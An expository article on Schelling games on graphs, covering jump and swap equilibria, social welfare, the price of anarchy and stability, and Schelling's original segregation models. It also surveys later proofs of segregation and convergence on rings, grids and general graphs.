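# Schelling games on graphs: how agents choose positions, and why their equilibria can be inefficient

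## What is a Schelling game on a graph?

A Schelling game on a graph is a mathematical model of how agents choose where to live, sit or work when they care only about who is next to them. The positions form a network. Agents of two or more types occupy the positions, one agent to each, and an agent moves whenever doing so would raise the share of its neighbours who are of its own type. The game is based on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1969 and 1971 described a model of residential segregation in which dissatisfied households relocate at random. Schelling games also model segregation, but their agents choose where to move deliberately. They can therefore be studied with game theory, which analyses situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do.

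Chauhan, Lenzner and Molitor (2018), in *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents*, introduced the first version. It had two types of agents, a tolerance threshold (a share of own-type neighbours above which an agent no longer cares) and a favourite position for each agent. Agents looked for acceptable neighbours first, then chose between equally good neighbourhoods by closeness to their favourite position. This model describes households in detail, but it is hard to prove theorems about. Elkind, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *Schelling Games on Graphs*, simplified it. They dropped the threshold, allowed any number of types, and replaced favourite positions with a cruder assumption that some agents never move, while the others jump to empty positions. Agarwal, Elkind and colleagues (2020), in *Swap Stability in Schelling Games on Graphs*, then studied the same model with agents who trade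 places. Agarwal, Elkind and colleagues (2021), in *Schelling Games on Graphs*, unified and extended the two papers in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

Most research still uses the simplified game. *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games* (Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues, 2026) describes the mainstream of research as the study of selfish agents on a graph who seek a high share of same-type neighbours. *Stability in Distance Preservation Games on Graphs* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2026) lists Schelling games among the best-known models for placing agents on a graph in a stable way.

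### Positions, types and utility

A graph, which research papers often call the topology, consists of nodes and edges. Each node is a position that one agent can occupy, and an edge between two nodes makes them neighbours. The nodes don't have to form a regular pattern. In *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences*, Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2026) motivate a close relative of the game with the example of a university that moves its staff into a refurbished factory, where the offices look nothing like a grid. Each office is a node, and an edge joins two offices that are close enough for their occupants to notice each other.

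There are $n$ agents, and each belongs to one of $k$ types. With two types it is customary to speak of red and blue agents. A placement puts every agent on a different node (papers also use the words assignment and allocation). Once a placement is fixed, each agent has a certain number of neighbours of the same type, $f_i$, and a certain number of other types, $e_i$, where $i$ is the agent's label. The agent's utility, the quantity that the agent tries to make as large as possible, is the share of own-type neighbours:

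$$u_i = \frac{f_i}{f_i + e_i}, \qquad \text{and } u_i = 0 \text{ if the agent has no neighbours.}$$

An agent with two neighbours of the same type and one of another has utility 2/3. Utility ranges from 0 to 1. Because there is no threshold, an agent with utility 9/10 will still move if it can get 1 at another node.

The formula counts only agents, so an empty neighbouring node does not affect an agent's utility. It also depends only on proportions, so an agent with a single neighbour of its own type is as well off as one with eight neighbours, all of its own type. *Modified Schelling Games* (Kanellopoulos, Kyropoulou and Voudouris, 2020) changes the formula for this reason, since in many plausible cases an agent would prefer to have many neighbours of its own type rather than a few. An isolated agent has utility 0, so an agent whose neighbours are all of other types gains nothing by moving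 to a node with no neighbouring agents.

An agent can be strategic, moving to raise its utility, or stubborn, always staying on a fixed node specified in the game's description. As examples of stubborn agents, Agarwal and colleagues have in mind older residents, or owners who owe more on the mortgage than the house is worth, who stay even when they no longer like the composition of the neighbourhood. Stubborn agents still count as neighbours, so they affect other agents' utility. Their own utility is set to 0 by convention and is not analysed.

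### Jumps, swaps and the two kinds of equilibrium

In a jump game, there are more nodes than agents. One strategic agent at a time may move to any empty node on the graph, and does so only if the move strictly increases its utility. The move empties the agent's old node, so if the old and new nodes are neighbours, the old node counts as empty when calculating the agent's new utility.

A swap game has as many agents as nodes. Two strategic agents can swap positions only if both strictly gain. Leaving out empty nodes doesn't change the game, because no swap could fill one and an empty node doesn't affect utility. Two agents of the same type never swap, because each would get the utility the other had before, so if one gained, the other would lose.

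An equilibrium is a placement at which the moving stops. In a jump game, this means that no strategic agent can gain by jumping to an empty node while everyone else stays put. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the placement and $(z, \mathbf{v}_{-i})$ is the same placement except that agent $i$ now sits on the empty node $z$, the condition is

$$u_i(\mathbf{v}) \ge u_i(z, \mathbf{v}_{-i}) \quad \text{for every strategic agent } i \text{ and every empty node } z.$$

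In a swap game the condition concerns pairs. Write $\mathbf{v}^{i \leftrightarrow j}$ for the placement after agents $i$ and $j$ have traded places. Then $\mathbf{v}$ is an equilibrium if, for every pair of strategic agents, at least one of the two fails to gain:

$$u_i(\mathbf{v}) \ge u_i(\mathbf{v}^{i \leftrightarrow j}) \quad \text{or} \quad u_j(\mathbf{v}) \ge u_j(\mathbf{v}^{i \leftrightarrow j}).$$

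Both definitions depend only on the placement, not on a starting position or an order of turns. A placement can therefore be an equilibrium even if no sequence of moves leads to it from the agents' current positions. The agents are also short-sighted. Each compares the current placement with one that is a single move away, without considering who might move next.

A jump equilibrium is a pure Nash equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, explain a Nash equilibrium as a combination of choices, one per agent, that no agent has a reason to abandon alone. It is pure if every agent picks one position outright. In some other games, agents choose by lottery. John Nash's theorem that an equilibrium always exists relies on such lotteries, so, as Alimi and colleagues point out, it does not guarantee that a pure equilibrium exists. A swap equilibrium is different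 because a swap involves two agents. Chauhan and colleagues classify it as a 2-coalitional equilibrium, meaning that no pair of agents has a reason to move together.

### A jump game on five nodes

In this example, the graph is a path of five nodes, numbered 1 to 5, where each node's neighbours are the nodes directly before and after it. Two red and two blue agents, all strategic, start in the placement R B R B _, with node 5 empty. The table shows their moves until they reach an equilibrium. Its last column gives the social welfare, which is the sum of the four agents' utilities.

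| Placement | Utilities at nodes 1 to 5 | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|
| R B R B _ | 0, 0, 0, 0, empty | 0 |
| R _ R B B | 0, empty, 0, 1/2, 1 | 1.5 |
| _ R R B B | empty, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 3 |
| R R _ B B | 1, 1, empty, 1, 1 | 4 |

At the start, every agent has only neighbours of the other colour, so all utilities are 0. The only empty node is node 5, whose only neighbour is the blue agent at node 4. Neither red agent would gain by jumping there, since its only neighbour would be blue. The blue agent at node 4 would not gain either, because it would leave node 4 empty and have no neighbours at node 5. The blue agent at node 2 would have a single blue neighbour at node 5 and therefore utility 1, so it jumps. Its jump also raises the utility of the blue agent at node 4 from 0 to 1/2.

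The jump has left node 2 empty and the red agent at node 1 with no neighbours. That agent jumps to node 2, next to the red agent at node 3, and gets utility 1. The red agent at node 3 now has one red and one blue neighbour, so its utility is 1/2. It jumps to the empty node 1, where its only neighbour is red, and gets utility 1. This leaves node 3 empty, so the blue agent at node 4 no longer has a red neighbour and its utility also rises from 1/2 to 1.

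In R R _ B B, everyone has utility 1, the largest possible share, so nobody can gain by moving and the placement is an equilibrium.

The agents could have arrived sooner. In R _ R B B the red agent at node 3 also has a profitable jump to node 2, and taking it leads straight to R R _ B B. Both routes end in the same place, and in this small game they have to, because apart from exchanging the colours there is no other equilibrium. A short check by the position of the empty node confirms it:

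- If an end node is empty, look at the agent next to it. The other agent of that colour has at least one neighbour of the opposite colour, and would get utility 1 by jumping to the end.
- If node 2 is empty, the agent at node 1 has no neighbours. When node 3 holds an agent of the same colour, the agent at node 1 gains by jumping to node 2. When it does not, the other agent of that colour has utility 0 somewhere further along and would get 1/2 at node 2. Node 4 is the mirror image.
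- If node 3 is empty and each side holds one red and one blue agent, all four utilities are 0. In R B _ R B the red agent at node 1 would get 1/2 in the middle. In R B _ B R the blue agent at node 2 would get 1 there.

### A swap game on four nodes

Without the fifth node, the same four agents fill the path. In the arrangement R B R B, no agent has a neighbour of the same colour, so social welfare is 0. No node is empty, so an agent can improve its position only by swapping with another agent.

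If the red agent at node 1 and the blue agent at node 2 swapped places, the placement would become B R R B. The red agent would go from 0 to 1/2, but the blue agent would be at the end of the path beside a red agent and still have 0. This swap does not happen because the blue agent does not strictly gain. If the blue agent at node 2 and the red agent at node 3 swap instead, the placement becomes R R B B, and each goes from 0 to 1/2, with one neighbour of each colour. The agents at the two ends each go from 0 to 1, although they took no part in the swap. Social welfare is now 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 3.

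No further swap benefits both parties. The agents at the ends already have utility 1, so they cannot gain from a swap. The middle two could only swap with each other, which would take both back to 0. So R R B B is an equilibrium. Welfare cannot reach 4, as it did on five nodes, because there is no empty node to separate the colours, so a red and a blue agent must be neighbours somewhere on the path.

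Agarwal and colleagues use this same path to show how stubborn agents can affect equilibria. The placement is R B R B, and the agents at nodes 1 and 2 are stubborn. Only the red agent at node 3 and the blue agent at node 4 can move, and only by trading with each other, which would give R B B R. The blue agent's utility would rise from 0 to 1/2, because one of its two neighbours would be the stubborn blue agent. The red agent would still have no red neighbours, so its utility would stay at 0 and it has no reason to agree. R B R B is therefore an equilibrium, with social welfare 0.

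The outcome depends on the word "strictly" in the swap rule. Deligkas and colleagues, studying the related game with anonymous preferences, also consider weak swaps, which happen when at least one agent is better off and neither is worse off. Under that rule, the red agent would not block the swap, and the agents would move out of the arrangement R B R B.

### Social welfare, price of anarchy and price of stability

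Social welfare is the usual yardstick for comparing placements. It is the sum of the utilities of the strategic agents,

$$\mathrm{SW}(\mathbf{v}) = \sum_{i \text{ strategic}} u_i(\mathbf{v}),$$

and no agent in the game tries to increase it. In the two worked examples every move happened to raise it, since the bystanders gained along with the movers. The rules do not ensure this. An agent who moves looks only at the utility waiting at the other end, and the neighbours at both ends of the move may gain or lose.

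The price of anarchy measures how much welfare agents lose when each acts in their own interest. It is a ratio that compares the worst Nash equilibrium with the best outcome anyone could have arranged. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed it for Internet traffic, where users choose routes without any authority to coordinate them. Computer scientists already measured what an algorithm loses through lack of information or computing power, and this ratio would measure the loss from lack of coordination. In 1999 they called it the coordination ratio. The abstract of the journal version, *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009), uses "price of anarchy", which is now the usual name.

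The price of stability, named by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, is the cost of the best equilibrium divided by the optimal cost. In a version of one of their examples, ten players all need a connection between the same two points. One link costs 1 in total, the other costs 10, and the players on a link split its cost equally. If all ten are on the expensive link, each pays 1. A player who switched alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, so nobody has a reason to switch, and this is an equilibrium. Having all ten on the cheap link is also an equilibrium, since each pays a tenth and would pay 10 by switching alone. The worst equilibrium costs ten times the optimum and the best one is optimal, so the price of anarchy is 10 and the price of stability is 1.

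In Schelling games the agents collect utility where these players pay costs, so the fraction turns over and the best placement goes on top. Let $\mathbf{v}^*$ be a placement with the highest possible social welfare. For a single game, Elkind and colleagues define, in effect,

$$\mathrm{PoA} = \max_{\mathbf{v} \text{ an equilibrium}} \frac{\mathrm{SW}(\mathbf{v}^*)}{\mathrm{SW}(\mathbf{v})}, \qquad \mathrm{PoS} = \min_{\mathbf{v} \text{ an equilibrium}} \frac{\mathrm{SW}(\mathbf{v}^*)}{\mathrm{SW}(\mathbf{v})}.$$

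The maximum is reached at the equilibrium with the lowest welfare, and the minimum at the one with the highest. A value of 1 means that the equilibrium achieves the highest possible welfare, and a value of 2 means that it achieves half of that. For a class of games, such as all jump games with two types, each price is the largest value it takes, or the limit it approaches, over all games in the class that have at least one equilibrium.

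The best placement $\mathbf{v}^*$ is deliberately not required to be an equilibrium. It represents what Anshelevich and colleagues describe as a central authority that can dictate a solution, even one that puts an agent on a node the agent would leave at the first opportunity. If the benchmark had to be an equilibrium, the price of stability would equal 1 in every game by definition, and the price of anarchy would only compare equilibria with one another, so neither would measure a loss common to all equilibria. With the unrestricted benchmark, the price of stability can be read as the loss that remains when someone can propose a placement but not enforce it, and so must choose one that the agents will not leave.

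Both prices are 1 on the five-node path and on the four-node path with four strategic agents. On five nodes, the only kind of equilibrium is R R _ B B, which has the maximum welfare of 4. On four nodes, the remaining arrangement, R B B R, is not an equilibrium because the red agent at node 1 and the blue agent at node 3 both gain by swapping. The only equilibria are therefore R R B B and its mirror image, which both have the maximum welfare of 3.

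With two stubborn agents, only two placements are possible, and both are equilibria. R B R B has welfare 0. R B B R has welfare 1/2, and it is an equilibrium because the blue agent at node 3 would lose by trading places with the red agent at node 4. The best equilibrium is also the best placement, so the price of stability is 1. The price of anarchy is unbounded because the worst equilibrium has welfare 0 while the best placement has welfare 1/2.

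## How does the game differ from Schelling's grid model?

### Schelling's line and board

The first version of the model used a row of symbols on paper. In *Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1969) used a column of random digits to arrange 70 people in a line, 35 of each of two kinds. Each person's neighbours are the four people on either side, and a person is content if at least half of these eight are of the same kind. Going from left to right, each discontented person moves to the nearest point where they would be content, squeezing in between two others. In the printed example, 24 people were discontented at the start. After two rounds everyone was content, and the line consisted of six blocks, each made up of one kind, with an average length of about twelve people.

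The rule does not require blocks that long. Strict alternation or blocks of five would also have satisfied everyone. The people wanted half of their neighbours to be like them and ended up with 81.5%, by the count Schelling published two years later in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971).

The 1971 paper also moved the experiment to a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, with 138 agents and about a third of the squares empty. An agent's neighbours are the occupants of the eight surrounding squares, and a discontented agent jumps to the nearest vacant square that meets its demand. Schelling did this by hand and told readers they could repeat it in ten minutes with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a sheet of paper. At the start, about half of agents' neighbours shared their colour, and 13 of the 138 agents had no neighbours of the other colour. With a demand of one-half, one order of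 moves raised the share of like-coloured neighbours to about four-fifths for one colour and five-sixths for the other, and the number of agents with no neighbours of the other colour rose to 54. A different order of moves from the same start separated the colours further and left two-thirds of the agents without a neighbour of the other colour.

In these two papers, discontented agents move to the nearest acceptable place, and chance enters mainly through the starting arrangement. Later authors usually describe the moves as random. Like the agents in a Schelling game, these agents do not anticipate one another's moves.

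Both papers also contain a second model, without a map. People stay in a single desirable area as long as the ratio of the other colour to their own does not exceed a personal limit. Suppose there are 100 people of each colour, with limits spread evenly from 2 down to 0. The 50 most tolerant of each colour could live there together, since even the least tolerant of them accepts a ratio of one to one. But the mixture also attracts outsiders. As soon as one colour arrives faster, the least tolerant members of the other leave. This worsens the ratio for those who stay, so more of them leave, until only one colour remains. Less tolerance can make a mixture stable. If the 60 least tolerant people of each colour refused any mixing, they would stay away, and the remaining 40 of each colour could live together.

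### How tolerant can the agents be?

In his 1971 hand experiments, Schelling called the segregation "striking" when agents wanted at least half their neighbours to be like them and "slight" when they wanted about one-third, with a steep rise between roughly 35% and 50%. At one-third, agents finished with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one. These results support a more cautious claim than the usual summary of the model, which is that segregation is almost complete even when agents accept being a local minority (a threshold τ below 1/2). *Combining segregation and integration* (2014) therefore overstates the 1971 results when it puts a switch to global segregation at about one-third.

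In one of the 1971 runs, agents wanted three neighbours of their own colour in the eight surrounding squares and did not care who occupied the other five, yet about 75% of their neighbours ended up being of their own colour. The run is not a clean test of a 3/8 threshold, because so many squares were empty that an average agent had only five or six neighbours, and three was often half of them.

Larger simulations have since settled the matter for the grid. An agent with at most eight neighbours can have only 23 different own-type shares, which are the fractions from 0 to 1 with denominators up to 8. Rifaki (2026) proved in *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model* that if the starting grid and the sequence of random choices stay fixed, the final level of segregation can change only when the threshold crosses one of these fractions. For instance, thresholds of 0.26 and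 0.28 both lie between 1/4 and 2/7, and no possible share falls between those two fractions, so agents make the same moves in both runs.

Rifaki also ran the model on grids of up to 320 by 320 squares, with a tenth of the squares empty and agents moving to random vacancies. The change from mixture to segregation was steepest at a threshold of about 0.275, just above 1/4. Once the threshold passes 1/4, two like neighbours out of eight are no longer enough, and the share of agents discontented at the start rises from 6% to 11%. Schelling's "one-third" rule still accepted two out of eight, which may partly explain why it produced so little segregation.

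On Schelling's grid, an agent that is content when three of its eight neighbours share its type accepts being outnumbered five to three. Even when every agent is this tolerant, the grid separates into areas where most agents have few neighbours of the other type.

### What mathematicians proved about the random process

*An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation* (Brandt, Immorlica and colleagues, 2012) proved how the size of single-type areas depends on the size of the city, which simulations could not show. The city is a ring of $n$ agents, each of whom wants at least half of the $2w$ nearest agents, $w$ on each side, to be of the same type. The types are random at the start, and randomly chosen pairs of unhappy agents of opposite types trade places. The average length of a single-type block in the final arrangement does not depend on $n$ and is at most polynomial in $w$, so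 a larger city has more blocks, but they are no longer on average.

The proof by Brandt and colleagues relies on what they call firewalls, which are runs of $w+1$ agents of the same type. Each agent in a firewall has at least $w$ like neighbours out of $2w$, so with τ = 1/2 it is content whatever happens outside the run, and it never moves. They showed that firewalls of both types are likely to form fairly close to any position, on both sides of it, and these stop a block from spreading. *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals* (Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2015) summarises later work that lowered the bound on the average block length to a constant multiple of $w$.

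Greater tolerance makes the blocks much longer. Barmpalias and colleagues proved in 2014 that on the ring, for thresholds between about 0.3531 and 1/2, the length grows exponentially in $w$. Immorlica and colleagues attribute this to the random starting arrangement, in which nearly everyone is content when the threshold is below 1/2. Discontented agents are exponentially rare and sit in areas where one type dominates. As they leave, the dominant type's local share grows, agents next to the area become discontented, and the area spreads until it meets one dominated by the opposite type. These areas start far apart, so each can spread a long way first.

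Immorlica and colleagues then proved a similar result on a two-dimensional grid whose opposite edges are joined. Agents look at a square with sides of $2w+1$ nodes. In this version nobody changes places. A randomly chosen unhappy node switches colour, as if a household left the city and a newcomer of the other type took the house. For a threshold $\tau = (1-\varepsilon)/2$, with $\varepsilon$ small and the grid large enough, the expected radius of the single-colour area around a random node is at least

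$$e^{c\,\varepsilon^2 w^2}$$

for some constant $c > 0$. The exponent shrinks as τ approaches 1/2, so within this range the less tolerant agents end up in smaller areas. The pattern does not continue indefinitely. When both types have thresholds below 1/4, according to another result of Barmpalias and colleagues, almost no node ever changes colour.

*Self-organized Segregation on the Grid* (2017) extended the grid theory to a wider range of thresholds and added an upper bound, which implies that a single type is very unlikely to take over the whole grid. The case τ = 1/2 on the grid was still open then. All of these theorems describe what typically happens when the city starts from a random arrangement. They don't rule out other stable arrangements that the process rarely or never reaches.

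### Segregation among agents who prefer a mixture

A threshold agent tolerates neighbours of the other type but doesn't seek them. Schelling also modelled agents who wanted such neighbours, for example by setting both a lower and an upper limit on like neighbours. These runs took many more moves. The minority tended to spread out in lines instead of clustering, and patches of empty squares opened up inside areas densely settled by one colour.

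Agents who like mixing can still end up almost completely segregated under a different rule of movement. Zhang (2004), in *Residential segregation in an all-integrationist world*, placed black and white agents on a full grid with joined edges. Every agent likes a half-and-half neighbourhood best, but prefers having only same-colour neighbours to having none. At each step, two randomly chosen agents consider trading places. One may pay the other, so they are likely to trade if it raises their combined payoff, although random influences sometimes make them choose the worse option.

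Suppose that an agent's payoff is 1 in an evenly mixed neighbourhood, 1/2 among only like neighbours and 0 among only unlike ones, and changes linearly between those points. A white agent whose neighbours are 80% white considers trading places with a black agent whose neighbours are 60% white. The trade would bring the white agent closer to an even mixture, raising its payoff from 0.7 to 0.9. The black agent's share of like neighbours would fall from 40% to 20%, and its payoff from 0.8 to 0.4. The loss is twice the gain, so no payment between them can make both better off. If they started in each other's places, the reverse trade would raise their combined payoff by 0.2 and move both to places with more neighbours of their own colour.

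The same holds for every trade in this model. Zhang proved that the two traders' combined payoff rises exactly when the number of black–white neighbouring pairs falls. In the long run, when random influences are weak, the city is therefore almost always in an arrangement with the fewest such pairs. This result holds however strongly people prefer an even mixture, but it requires that they find one extreme worse than the other. If the payoffs at the two extremes were equal, no trade would change the combined payoff. The traders also ignore the effect on their neighbours, many of whom lose when a neighbourhood moves away from an even mixture.

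Immorlica and colleagues question whether this long-run prediction applies in practice. The process takes a very long time to reach the most segregated arrangements, and it can stay in moderately segregated ones for an exponential number of steps. The arrangements with the fewest mixed pairs also have regular boundaries, unlike those of real cities.

Segregation of this kind can occur without side payments or mistakes. Pancs and Vriend (2007) revisited Schelling's model and found that even agents who strictly prefer perfect integration may segregate when each moves to the best available place. Van Dissel, Pham and Merbis (2026), in *Symmetric preferences, asymmetric outcomes*, likewise note that such a preference does not prevent segregation if agents move whenever they strictly gain. Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg (2012), in *Segregation That No One Seeks*, conclude from another family of models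 that many individual motives can produce segregation. One can therefore infer little about what residents want from the fact that their city is segregated.

### The threshold game

Chauhan and colleagues kept Schelling's threshold and replaced the relocation rule with a strategic choice. If $f$ is the number of an agent's own-type neighbours and $e$ the number of others, the first part of the agent's cost in their model is

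$$\max\left(0,\ \tau - \frac{f}{f+e}\right).$$

An agent with no neighbours has cost τ. The second part of the cost, the distance to the agent's favourite node plus 1, only breaks ties. Chauhan and colleagues also study a version without favourite nodes, which they consider very close to the original model, and one in which all agents share a favourite, such as the most popular spot in a city.

The argument for strategic moves, according to *Topological Influence and Locality in Swap Schelling Games* (2020), is that real people would choose the place that suits them best rather than relocate at random. This is a stronger objection to the later random models than to Schelling's own, where agents did pick their destination, though they accepted the nearest satisfactory one. Under the 1971 rule, agents who cannot reach the threshold anywhere have no satisfactory square to go to, but in the game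 they still move to raise their share from 1/8 to 1/4, even if they want 1/2. The overall pattern seems to survive the change, as Chauhan and colleagues found equilibria that looked much like Schelling's results in a simulation with 5,000 agents of each type and τ = 1/2.

Without the favourite nodes, minimising the cost is the same as maximising the smaller of τ and the own-type share, which is how Kanellopoulos and colleagues write the utility. An agent gains from a move exactly when its present share is below τ and the new share is higher. Setting τ = 1 makes the cost 1 minus the share. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the strategic agents in the simplified game have this preference.

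In the jump game on five nodes, the threshold τ determines whether the two colours end up separated. The agents started from R B R B _ and reached _ R R B B after two jumps, when the agents at nodes 3 and 4 each had one red and one blue neighbour. With τ = 1/2 everyone is now content, so the game ends with a red and a blue agent next to each other. With τ = 1 the red agent at node 3 jumps to node 1, and the game ends at R R _ B B with the colours separated.

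On this path the only possible shares are 0, 1/2 and 1, so any threshold above 1/2 produces the same moves as a threshold of 1. On a grid with eight neighbours, the same is true of any threshold above 7/8. Setting τ = 1 is therefore less extreme than it may sound, at least on graphs where nodes have few neighbours.

The table compares the models. For the threshold game it leaves out the favourite nodes.

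| Model | Space | Types | What an agent wants | How agents move | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line and board, 1969 and 1971 | Line of 70; board of 13 × 16 squares | 2 | An own-type share of at least τ | To the nearest acceptable place | What pattern appears? |
| Random process, 2012 onwards | Large ring or grid | 2 | An own-type share of at least τ | Random unhappy agents swap, or change colour | How large do single-type areas typically become? |
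| Trades with side payments, 2004 | Full grid with joined edges | 2 | An even mixture, but all like rather than all unlike | Random pairs usually swap if their combined payoff rises | Which arrangements prevail in the long run? |
| Threshold game, 2018 | Any connected graph | 2 | The highest own-type share, up to τ | Any jump that helps the agent, or any swap that helps both | Do the moves end, and how good is the result? |
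| Simplified game, 2019 onwards | Any graph | Any number | The highest own-type share | The same, but stubborn agents never move | Does an equilibrium exist, can one find it, and how much welfare does it lose? |

The two games developed in parallel. *Convergence and Hardness of Strategic Schelling Segregation* (2019) extended the threshold game to any number of types in the same year the simplified game appeared.

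### What a threshold of 1 costs

Elkind and colleagues dropped the threshold because they wanted a mathematically simpler model that captures the same phenomena. They observe that the positive results for the 2018 model cover only special cases of the utility function and highly regular graphs.

The simplified game probably does not capture all of the same phenomena. Schelling found that agents who ask for little separation get a lot of it. *Diversity-seeking Jump Games in Networks* (2023) calls the games with τ = 1 "similarity-seeking", and it is unsurprising if agents who seek only their own kind end up among them. A model that starts from this preference cannot explain how tolerant people come to live apart. For his model of a single area, Schelling also deliberately left open the possibility that people like a mixture and that their limit is the point at which being outnumbered outweighs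 that liking. Setting τ = 1 excludes this interpretation, because every additional neighbour of another type lowers an agent's utility unless that utility is already 0.

One defence of the simplification is that the threshold doesn't express a taste for mixing either. *Single-Peaked Jump Schelling Games* (2023) points out that threshold agents are as content in a fully segregated neighbourhood as in one that barely meets their demand. To model people who value diversity, the utility has to fall again when the own-type share becomes too high, which lowering the threshold τ does not achieve.

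The simplified game raises different questions. On an irregular graph, agents who all want to be among their own type may have no stable placement, or may get stuck in one that is bad for them. Schelling's results give no reason to expect either problem, and both remain puzzling even though the agents' preferences are simple. With τ = 1, utility also reflects every difference between shares. In the placement _ R R B B, threshold agents with τ = 1/2 have nothing to gain, so by their standard it is as good as R R _ B B. With τ = 1, welfare is 3 in the first placement and 4 in the second.

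The planner who sets the benchmark for the price of anarchy also maximises own-type shares, so the ratio measures welfare lost by the standard of agents who want to be apart, not the harm that segregation does. *A Dynamic Model of Residential Segregation* (Zhang, 2004) shows more generally that such welfare results depend on the utilities a model assumes. In that model white agents prefer white neighbours, black agents care only about the price of housing, and every move that benefits the movers raises total utility by twice their gain. Segregation is then socially optimal, but in simulations with slightly non-linear utilities the same segregation appears without being optimal.

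One has to measure separately how mixed an equilibrium is. Later work on Schelling games uses the degree of integration, the number of agents with at least one neighbour of another type. On the 1971 board, 54 of the 138 agents finished with no neighbours of the other colour, so the degree of integration was 84.

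## Does an equilibrium always exist, and do the agents' moves reach it?

In the worked examples on paths, the agents ran out of profitable moves after a few steps, but this is not guaranteed in general. Neighbours made worse off by a move may then move themselves, and the agents could eventually return to where they began. Whether such a cycle is possible depends on the graph. On a few small graphs, no equilibrium exists because some agent can gain by moving in every placement. All agents below are strategic and have τ = 1 unless a different threshold is given.

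### Potential functions

A potential function assigns each placement a number that rises with every improving move. A game has only finitely many placements, so the number cannot rise forever and the moves must stop, which can happen only at an equilibrium. A game with a potential function therefore has an equilibrium, and the agents reach one from any starting placement and in any order of moves. If a cycle of improving moves exists, there is no potential function, because the number would have to be higher when the agents return to a placement than when they left it.

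On a regular graph, where every node has δ neighbours, each swap that benefits both agents increases the number of same-type edges, meaning edges whose two ends hold agents of the same type. Suppose a red agent at node $u$ and a blue agent at node $v$ swap places and both gain. Since both nodes have δ neighbours, an agent with a higher share of same-type neighbours also has more of them. The red agent therefore has at least one more red neighbour at $v$ than it had at $u$, and the blue agent has at least one more blue neighbour at $u$ than it had at $v$. Only edges that touch $u$ or $v$ can change, and if $u$ and $v are neighbours, the edge between them joins a red and a blue agent both before and after the swap. The number of same-type edges therefore rises by at least 2, so on a graph with $m$ edges the agents stop after at most $m/2$ swaps.

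A ring of six nodes shows how the number of same-type edges rises with each swap. In R B R B R B, every agent has utility 0 and there are no same-type edges. If the agents at nodes 2 and 3 swap, the ring becomes R R B B R B, with two same-type edges. If those at nodes 5 and 6 then swap, it becomes R R B B B R, with four. Since nodes 6 and 1 are neighbours, the three red agents now form one block and the three blue agents another. A ring with both colours must have at least two mixed edges, so four is the maximum and no profitable swap remains.

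Chauhan and colleagues proved this result in 2018 for two types and any threshold. Echzell and colleagues extended it to any number of types in *Convergence and Hardness of Strategic Schelling Segregation*. The argument still holds with a threshold, because agents with a threshold also swap only if their share of own-type neighbours rises.

### Nodes with unequal numbers of neighbours

With two types, a red agent and a blue agent who are not neighbours will swap exactly when their shares of same-type neighbours sum to less than 1. Let the red agent at $u$ have share $p$ and the blue agent at $v$ have share $q$. Every node is occupied in a swap game, so the red agent would have share $1-q$ at $v$ and the blue agent would have share $1-p$ at $u$. The red agent gains if $1-q > p$ and the blue agent gains if $1-p > q$. Both conditions are equivalent to $p + q < 1$, so the two always agree on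 whether to swap. *Topological Influence and Locality in Swap Schelling Games* states this rule, with a small correction for agents who are neighbours.

The same notation gives the effect of the swap on the number of same-type edges, Φ. If $u$ has $d_u$ neighbours and $v$ has $d_v$, then

$$\text{change in } \Phi = d_u(1-2p) + d_v(1-2q).$$

On a regular graph this equals $2\delta(1-p-q)$, which is positive exactly when the agents want to swap. It is also positive on any graph if both shares are below 1/2. This explains another theorem of Chauhan and colleagues, that swaps always end with two types and τ at most 1/2. Agents with such a threshold are content with a share of 1/2, so only agents below 1/2 swap. A slightly longer count gives the same conclusion for agents who are neighbours. The argument fails with three types, because when a red agent leaves a node with few red neighbours, the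 blue agent who replaces it may find mostly green neighbours there.

When agents want more than half of their neighbours to share their colour, a swap between positions with different numbers of neighbours can benefit both agents and still lower Φ. For example, a blue agent with four neighbours, three of them blue, has share 3/4, and a red agent on a leaf (a node with a single neighbour) beside a different blue agent has share 0. They swap, because this raises the blue agent's share to 1 and the red agent's to 1/4. But the blue agent goes from three blue neighbours to one, while the red agent goes from no red neighbours to one, so Φ falls by 1.

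Bilò and colleagues worked out how much the number of neighbours can vary between nodes before a swap can fail to raise Φ. If the numbers at any two nodes differ by at most one, every swap still raises Φ, for any number of types. This covers all paths, where the end nodes have one neighbour and the others two. If the numbers differ by two, a swap can leave Φ unchanged. On an ordinary grid, inner nodes have four neighbours, border nodes three and corners two. Swaps still end there, because after one leaves Φ unchanged, another such swap can't happen at the same place until a nearby swap has raised Φ. On a grid that also counts diagonal neighbours, inner nodes have eight neighbours, border nodes five and corners three, and the swaps can cycle.

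### Jumps on paths and rings, and the case of stars

Jumps need a different count, because each jump changes which nodes are empty. Agarwal and colleagues found one that works for graphs in which no node has more than two neighbours, which are made up of paths and rings. They give an edge the value 1 if its ends hold agents of the same type, 0 if they hold agents of different types, and 1/3 if at least one end is empty. The potential is the sum of these values.

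Suppose that an agent gains by jumping from node $v$ to the empty node $w$.

- Before the jump, every edge at $w$ is worth 1/3. The agent must find at least one own-type neighbour there. If $w$ has one edge, its value rises from 1/3 to 1. If $w$ has two edges, their total rises from 2/3 to at least 1.
- After the jump, every edge at $v$ is worth 1/3. The agent's utility at $v$ was below 1. If $v$ has one edge, that edge was worth at most 1/3, so nothing is lost. If $v$ has two edges, they were worth at most 1 together, and they are now worth 2/3.

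The gain at $w$ is thus at least 1/3 and the loss at $v$ at most 1/3. They could cancel only if the agent had one neighbour of its own type and one of another type at both nodes, but then its utility would be 1/2 at both and it would not have jumped. If $v$ and $w$ are neighbours, the edge between them has an empty end before and after the jump and keeps its value. Each jump therefore raises the sum by at least 1/3. Since the sum cannot exceed the number of edges $m$, there are at most $3m$ jumps.

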